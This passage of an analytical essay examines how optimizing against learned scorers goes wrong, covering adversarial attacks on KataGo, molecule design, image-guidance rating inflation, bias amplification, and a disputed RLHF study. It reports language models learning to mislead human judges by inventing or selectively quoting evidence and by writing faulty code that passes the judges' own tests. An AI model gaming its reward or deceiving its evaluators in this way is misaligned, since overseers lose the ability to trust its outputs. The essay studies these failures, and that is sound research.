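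The learned scorer made these errors at positions that legal play could reach. Looking further ahead made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. The result also counts against a simple form of the argument from richness, because KataGo had this weakness even though it had learned from an enormous number of games and judged ordinary positions extremely well.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions, training it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and using a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring strategy. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so correcting a scorer of real-world outcomes would probably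 be harder.

This case differs from an agent acting on its own values because a hostile opponent, rather than KataGo itself, was searching for positions that KataGo overrated. In training, KataGo had played against copies of itself, which shared its blind spot and had no reason to exploit it, so the blind spot could survive millions of games without doing visible harm. This suggests that ordinary use may leave many errors undisturbed, while a search aimed directly at high ratings, as in reward guidance, is more like the hostile opponent.

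### Molecules that people can make and test

Drug design more closely resembles an agent optimizing its own scorer. A program searches for molecules that a learned predictor rates as effective, and chemists then try to make them. The rules of chemical bonding restrict the search, and a laboratory test can show whether the rating was right.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, checked without a laboratory whether optimizers were exploiting a predictor's errors. They split the measurements for a protein into two halves, trained a predictor on the first half, and used optimizers to search for molecules that it rated highly. They then scored the same molecules with two control predictors that the search had not used, one trained on the first half with a different random seed and the other trained on the second half.

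The optimized rating rose well above both control ratings. The first control used the same training data, so disagreement with it suggests peculiarities of a single trained network. Any further disagreement with the second control suggests peculiarities of the training data. The ratings diverged even though every candidate obeyed the basic rules of chemistry.

*Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) gives a simpler explanation. The predictors already gave conflicting ratings to molecules in the original data. The molecules the first predictor rated highest tended to get lower ratings from the controls, another case of the winner's curse. With more suitable predictors, the optimized molecules received high ratings from all three.

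Their result weakens the idea that the search had found strange molecules far from the data. It also supports optimism about better scorers, as the results with stronger text scorers did. But an optimizer guided by the original predictor would still have returned overrated molecules. Agreement among predictors also doesn't prove that a molecule is a good drug, since the predictors may share errors.

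Laboratory tests avoid that difficulty. *A Generative Deep Learning Approach to De Novo Antibiotic Design* (Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues, 2025) describes making and testing 24 molecules designed with generative models and learned predictors. Seven selectively killed or inhibited the intended bacteria. According to MIT's announcement of the work, the team chose 80 designs against gonorrhoea, but suppliers could make only two, and one of those worked well. The team could make and test 22 of about 90 designs against *Staphylococcus aureus*, and six were strongly active.

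In this project, physical limits stopped most of the designs before anyone could test them. A molecule that can't be made wastes time and money but cannot poison anyone, which is the kind of failure the defender of diffusion planners had in mind. But the limits did not select for accurate ratings. Of the 24 molecules that chemists could make, 17 did not show the desired activity. Some of those failures may reflect uncertainty already included in the predictions, because a predictor that gives a molecule a 30% chance of working is not wrong when that molecule fails.

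In *Generative AI for Designing and Validating Easily Synthesizable and Structurally Novel Antibiotics*, Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the limits earlier, during the search itself. Their program assembled molecules from available ingredients using known reactions, so it searched a space of nearly 30 billion molecules that chemists could probably make. This largely solved the problem of impossible designs, but only six of the 58 molecules the team obtained were active against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that often resists existing drugs.

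Both projects produced useful molecules despite these errors, because chemists could test dozens of candidates and discard the failures. The drug-design equivalent of the realistic skeleton would be a molecule that kills the bacteria but also damages the patient's liver. Chemists can make such a molecule as easily as a safe one, so restricting the search to molecules they can make would not exclude it.

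## Whether people notice the failures

One objection is that people notice and correct bad outputs, so these failures are weak evidence about a disaster that nobody corrects in time. Anyone who sees a garish image can recognize the problem at a glance, turn down the guidance weight and try again. Chemists can also discard a bad molecule, but they have to test it first.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say exploiting a learned scorer does less harm than misleading people, because people can reject outputs they recognize as bad.

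### What self-correction requires

Looking at a garish picture helps reveal the scorer's mistakes because the viewer is a better judge. The scorer may rate neon skin highly, but the viewer knows what skin looks like. Looking again won't help if the viewer tends to make the same mistake.

The viewer also has to look before anything irreversible happens. Someone who generates a bad picture loses a few seconds, but nobody can undo the demolition of a bridge.

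Finally, people can notice a fault only if it shows in what they look at. Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance Matters*, raised the CFG weight of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL from 5.5 to 10 in small steps. A benchmark's measure of variety fell at every step, from 0.440 to 0.404, while its measure of how well pictures matched their prompts rose from 0.564 to 0.594. Someone who makes one picture at a time sees the better match but misses the loss of variety. This loss can happen even with an exact scorer, but it shows the limits of adjusting the weight by eye, because people stop lowering the weight when they no longer see damage, and any damage they can't see remains.

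### Why the best-known failures are visible

Well-known failures are mostly visible ones, because people usually learn of a failure when somebody notices it. Suppose strong optimization causes 100 visible failures and 100 hidden ones, and people notice 90 of the visible failures but only five of the hidden ones. About 95% of the known failures are then visible, although only half of all the failures are. The same selection affects the comparison with learned values, because a garish picture of a dog is a good illustration only if readers can see what is wrong with it.

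The known cases don't show that hidden failures are common, because they would look much the same if hidden failures were rare. To find out how common they are, researchers have to measure what a casual viewer wouldn't notice, for example by counting features across thousands of pictures or checking answers against a key.

### Ratings that rise as pictures get worse

Xie and colleagues generated pictures of "An astronaut riding a horse" with Stable Diffusion XL and rated them with HPS v2, a version of the preference scorer HPS:

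| CFG weight | HPS v2 rating |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 31.45 |
| 10 | 32.23 |
| 15 | 32.57 |
| 20 | 32.60 |

The pictures got visibly worse at the larger weights while their rating kept rising, though only slightly at the end. A person looking at the pictures would have stopped raising the weight sooner than a program that relied on the rating.

The same pattern appeared across 100 prompts. Ratings from HPS v2, ImageReward and CLIP rose as the weight went from 5.5 to 20, but those from PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor did not. Xie and colleagues still include PickScore among the strongly affected scorers in their discussion. Hong and colleagues' test of structural defects showed that the aesthetic predictor isn't a reliable measure of damage in general.

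Part of the rise could be deserved, because stronger guidance also makes pictures fit their prompts better. Xie and colleagues therefore changed only the colour saturation of 20 real photographs. The HPS v2 rating rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them, and the ImageReward rating also rose significantly for 14. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that saturation itself raises both ratings.

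To show how easily this could mislead researchers, Xie and colleagues designed a guidance method, Transcendent Diffusion Guidance, that would gain ratings without improving pictures. It blanks out a random half of the prompt and pushes the sample away from both the model's prediction for the weakened prompt and the usual unconditional prediction. They tuned its settings for the highest win rate on HPS v2. On three sets of prompts, the method beat ordinary CFG with a weight of 5.5 in 62% to 67% of comparisons.

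They then calculated how much of the method amounted to turning up the CFG weight. Let Δ be the difference that CFG multiplies by γ. Any other method's push has a part parallel to Δ and a part at right angles to it, and its effective weight is

γₑ = (size of the parallel part) / (size of Δ)

averaged over the sampling steps. For the new method this came to about 8.3. Against ordinary CFG at that weight, its win rate on HPS v2 fell to between 47% and 50%, so almost all of its apparent advantage had come from stronger guidance.

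Most of the seven published methods put through the same comparison lost part of their advantage. Adaptive projected guidance, the repair for oversaturation described earlier, was an exception because it had little advantage to begin with. It won only 18% to 22% of HPS v2 comparisons with ordinary CFG. Xie and colleagues think it did badly because it removes the saturation that raises HPS v2 scores. However, its average rating was slightly higher than ordinary CFG's on two of the prompt sets, which is hard to reconcile with so few wins.

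The study did not ask people to rate the pictures, so the claim that quality fell rests on examples and other automatic measures. On 30,000 captions, increasing the weight from 5.5 to about 10.8 raised the HPS v2 rating from 28.73 to 29.22 but worsened the Fréchet distance to real pictures from 13.56 to 14.21. That distance also increases when the pictures are less varied, so it doesn't measure garishness alone.

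Oversaturation is very easy to see, yet a researcher who compared only average ratings could still have published the new method as an improvement. People can correct the failure quickly only if somebody looks at the pictures, and developers use scorers largely because looking at every picture takes too long.

### Faults that appear only across many pictures

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, counted what reward optimization did to the people in generated pictures. They used ReNO, a method that adjusts the random noise from which a picture starts, following the gradient of

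K(noise) + λ × (rating of the resulting picture)

where K helps keep the noise ordinary. ReNO leaves the generator itself unchanged, which probably helps the results look like normal pictures. They ran 100 rounds of adjustment on three fast generators, with several different scorers.

One experiment used prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", varying the gender, race and activity. A classifier labelled the pictures as sexual or not, before and after optimization. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share labelled sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. A separate measure of exposed skin showed a similar gap, with an increase 2.3 times as large for women, which suggests that the difference isn't just the classifier being quicker to flag women.

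A user who asked for a woman holding a book would notice if the woman in the picture had no clothes on. If 19 pictures in 100 change this way, a developer who looks at ten has an 88% chance of seeing at least one such picture. The difference in how often this happens to women and men is harder to spot, and reliably confirming it would take more than a hundred pictures of each.

The other experiment concerned prompts that mentioned no race or gender, such as one for a doctor working in a hospital. Abdel Magid and colleagues first searched for starting noise that gave a picture of, say, an Asian woman, then optimized the rating and classified the person again. Of the pictures that began with a non-White person, these shares ended with a White one:

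| Scorer | Became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Pictures that began with a White person almost always still showed a White person after optimization. Optimizing with ImageReward also turned women into men more than 39% of the time.

The scorers probably caused much of the change. The starting noise was unusual because a search had produced it, so almost any disturbance might have returned the picture to the generator's usual kind of doctor. But when the researchers reversed the optimization to lower the rating, non-White people mostly stayed non-White. The percentages are less certain, because the classifier assigned race by comparing each picture with portraits of people who had reported their own race.

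A picture of a White doctor is a good answer to a request for a doctor, so someone who sees only that picture has no reason to reject it. The fault becomes visible only when someone compares many pictures or knows what each looked like before strong guidance changed it. Still, one research group found it by counting, so people can find faults like this if they think to look.

### A bias that the judges share

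Counting faults helps only if people know what should count as one, and sometimes their judgement has the same bias as the scorer's. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 participants ranked sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference", and all of them then rated how attractive each face was.

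Mannering and colleagues then compared only the two real photographs in each set, to remove differences between real and generated images. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic wording. It seemed weaker among people who took longer over the survey, but that result was not statistically significant.

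Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so ranking a face highly may have made it seem more attractive. The photographs may also have differed in quality, although none was labeled "blurry".

Asking more people wouldn't remove a bias that most of them share. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate a public leaderboard, which ranks image generators by votes between pairs of pictures. Against less attractive real faces, the generated faces led by about 124 rating points, which means winning roughly two votes in three. When the real faces were more attractive, the real faces led by about 12 points, though the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller. The researchers chose these pairs deliberately, so the simulation shows that a leaderboard could go wrong this way, but it doesn't measure how far existing leaderboards do.

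To see whether scorers have the same bias, researchers edited 40 facial features one at a time and recorded how five preference scorers responded. Attractiveness was the feature most strongly correlated with the ratings of four scorers: HPS v2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPS v3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward it ranked fourth, at 0.30. Editing a face to make it more attractive may change other features too, but HPS v3 ratings also correlated with attractiveness in two collections of real photographs, at 0.35 in each.

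CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor, which were not trained on the same kind of preference votes, did not show this pattern. Several of the preference scorers started as copies of CLIP, so they probably picked up the bias from the votes.

Optimization then made the bias much stronger. Mannering and colleagues requested "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to raise the HPS v2.1 rating over 20 steps. A separate network estimated attractiveness from 0 to 1, and its average estimate rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. The HPS v2.1 rating is computed from both the image and the prompt, yet it rose as the pictures stopped matching the request.

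Someone who had asked for an unattractive face would see at once that optimization had made it more attractive. Attractiveness also rose when the request was for "a photo of a face", but that change is much harder to notice. Users are therefore more likely to notice the bias when it conflicts with what they asked for.

### Errors about people and copies of their biases

A scorer can give a picture too high a rating because it predicts people's judgements badly, or because it predicts them well and the people are biased. Write the rating as

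R = U + B + E

where U is true quality, B is the bias of human judges and E is the scorer's error in predicting them. People who check the output judge it by U + B. They can notice E, because the picture looks worse to them than its rating suggests, but B affects their own judgement too.

Suppose a rating is the sum of an option's quality, the judges' bias and the scorer's error, and that these three parts vary independently, each following a bell curve with average zero and the same spread. On average, an option rated 6 then gets 2 points from each part. The judges would give it 4 and see that the scorer's rating was too high. If engineers eliminate the scorer's error, an option rated 6 has on average 3 points of quality and 3 of bias. The judges would also give it 6, so they wouldn't notice that half of the rating is undeserved.

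Collecting more votes can reduce E, but votes of the same kind only help the scorer reproduce B more accurately. Reducing B takes a different question or a different kind of evidence. Mannering and colleagues' comparison of instructions suggests that asking about fidelity helps somewhat. They also corrected existing scorers by adding a fitted multiple of estimated attractiveness to each rating. For HPS v3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this lowered the correlation between ratings and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Someone has to identify the bias before making this correction, just as engineers have to spot a hack before adding a penalty for it.

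The bias toward attractive faces is mostly B, since the participants had it too. Structural defects that viewers can see but scorers fail to penalize belong to E. Saturated colour is probably a mixture of the two. Xie and colleagues cite psychological research finding that people like colourful pictures, so a scorer could correctly learn a moderate preference for colour and then extend it to colours so saturated that people find them ugly. The sexualized pictures are hard to classify. PickScore learned from the choices of anonymous web app users, and it may have predicted some of those users' choices accurately while misjudging what most people want when they ask for a picture of a woman holding a book.

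### Wrong answers that people approve

Text offers a clearer test, because researchers can compare people's approval with a known answer. Wen and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which optimizes a model against a scorer that imitates human judgements. In one task, the models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers. The researchers tried two scorers for this task, one trained on judgements of such arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, the models wrote programs and were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

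People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Correctness barely changed, but approval increased:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, scorer for arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general scorer | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
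| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

With the argument scorer, the judges did worse than chance. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the judges approved 65.1% of the later answers, up from 41.0% of the earlier ones. For programs, this approval rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence from the stories, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests.

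The training behind these results had serious problems, though the results seem to contradict the objection directly. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut each story to a small fraction of its length. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The scorers didn't see the stories at all. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the scorers had no way to reward it, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

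Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general scorer, giving both the model and the scorer the full text. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. The rating still rose during training, but accuracy rose with it, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the rating rose. This last run doesn't fully support the critique's claim that the missing text alone caused the original reward hacking, because the hacking disappeared even with the text missing.

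*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. The team says shortened inputs are common in practice, and that it withheld the stories from the scorer to imitate people who don't have time to check long documents. It stands by its claim that the deception was unintended.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges, and they only briefly examined the programming task, where the code also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Nobody has shown that the judges' errors were measured wrongly, so the original experiment still shows that training against a scorer with little access to the truth can produce answers that mislead hurried people. But it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does this. In the corrected experiment, giving correct answers was a good way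 to get high ratings, and optimization made the model answer correctly more often.

### Learned values that would fail visibly

An AI that designs kitchens might fail in much the same way as an image generator. The customer can inspect the whole design before anyone builds it, can tell whether the oven door has room to open, and loses little by rejecting a bad design. If optimizing the AI's learned values produced absurd kitchens, people would soon demand a better scorer or weaker optimization.

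Even some extreme failures would be visible in this sense. Yudkowsky describes a future in which one perfect moment repeats forever. Most people who saw an accurate forecast of it would immediately notice that something was missing and reject it, as they would a picture of a face without a nose. This check works only if the AI produces an accurate forecast and people read it before the plan begins.

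An AI that screens job applicants could fail more like the pictures of doctors. Each person it recommends might be well qualified, even though the overall pattern is unfair. An auditor could discover this by comparing thousands of decisions, but the employer might see nothing wrong with any single decision.

The comparison with garish images is weakest for an AI that learns its values from people's approval of short descriptions of plans. Its scorer would learn what makes a description convincing as well as what makes a plan good, and the people checking its proposals would respond to the same features. They could still discover from the results that a plan was bad, but if the plan took decades or couldn't be undone, they would find out too late to correct it.
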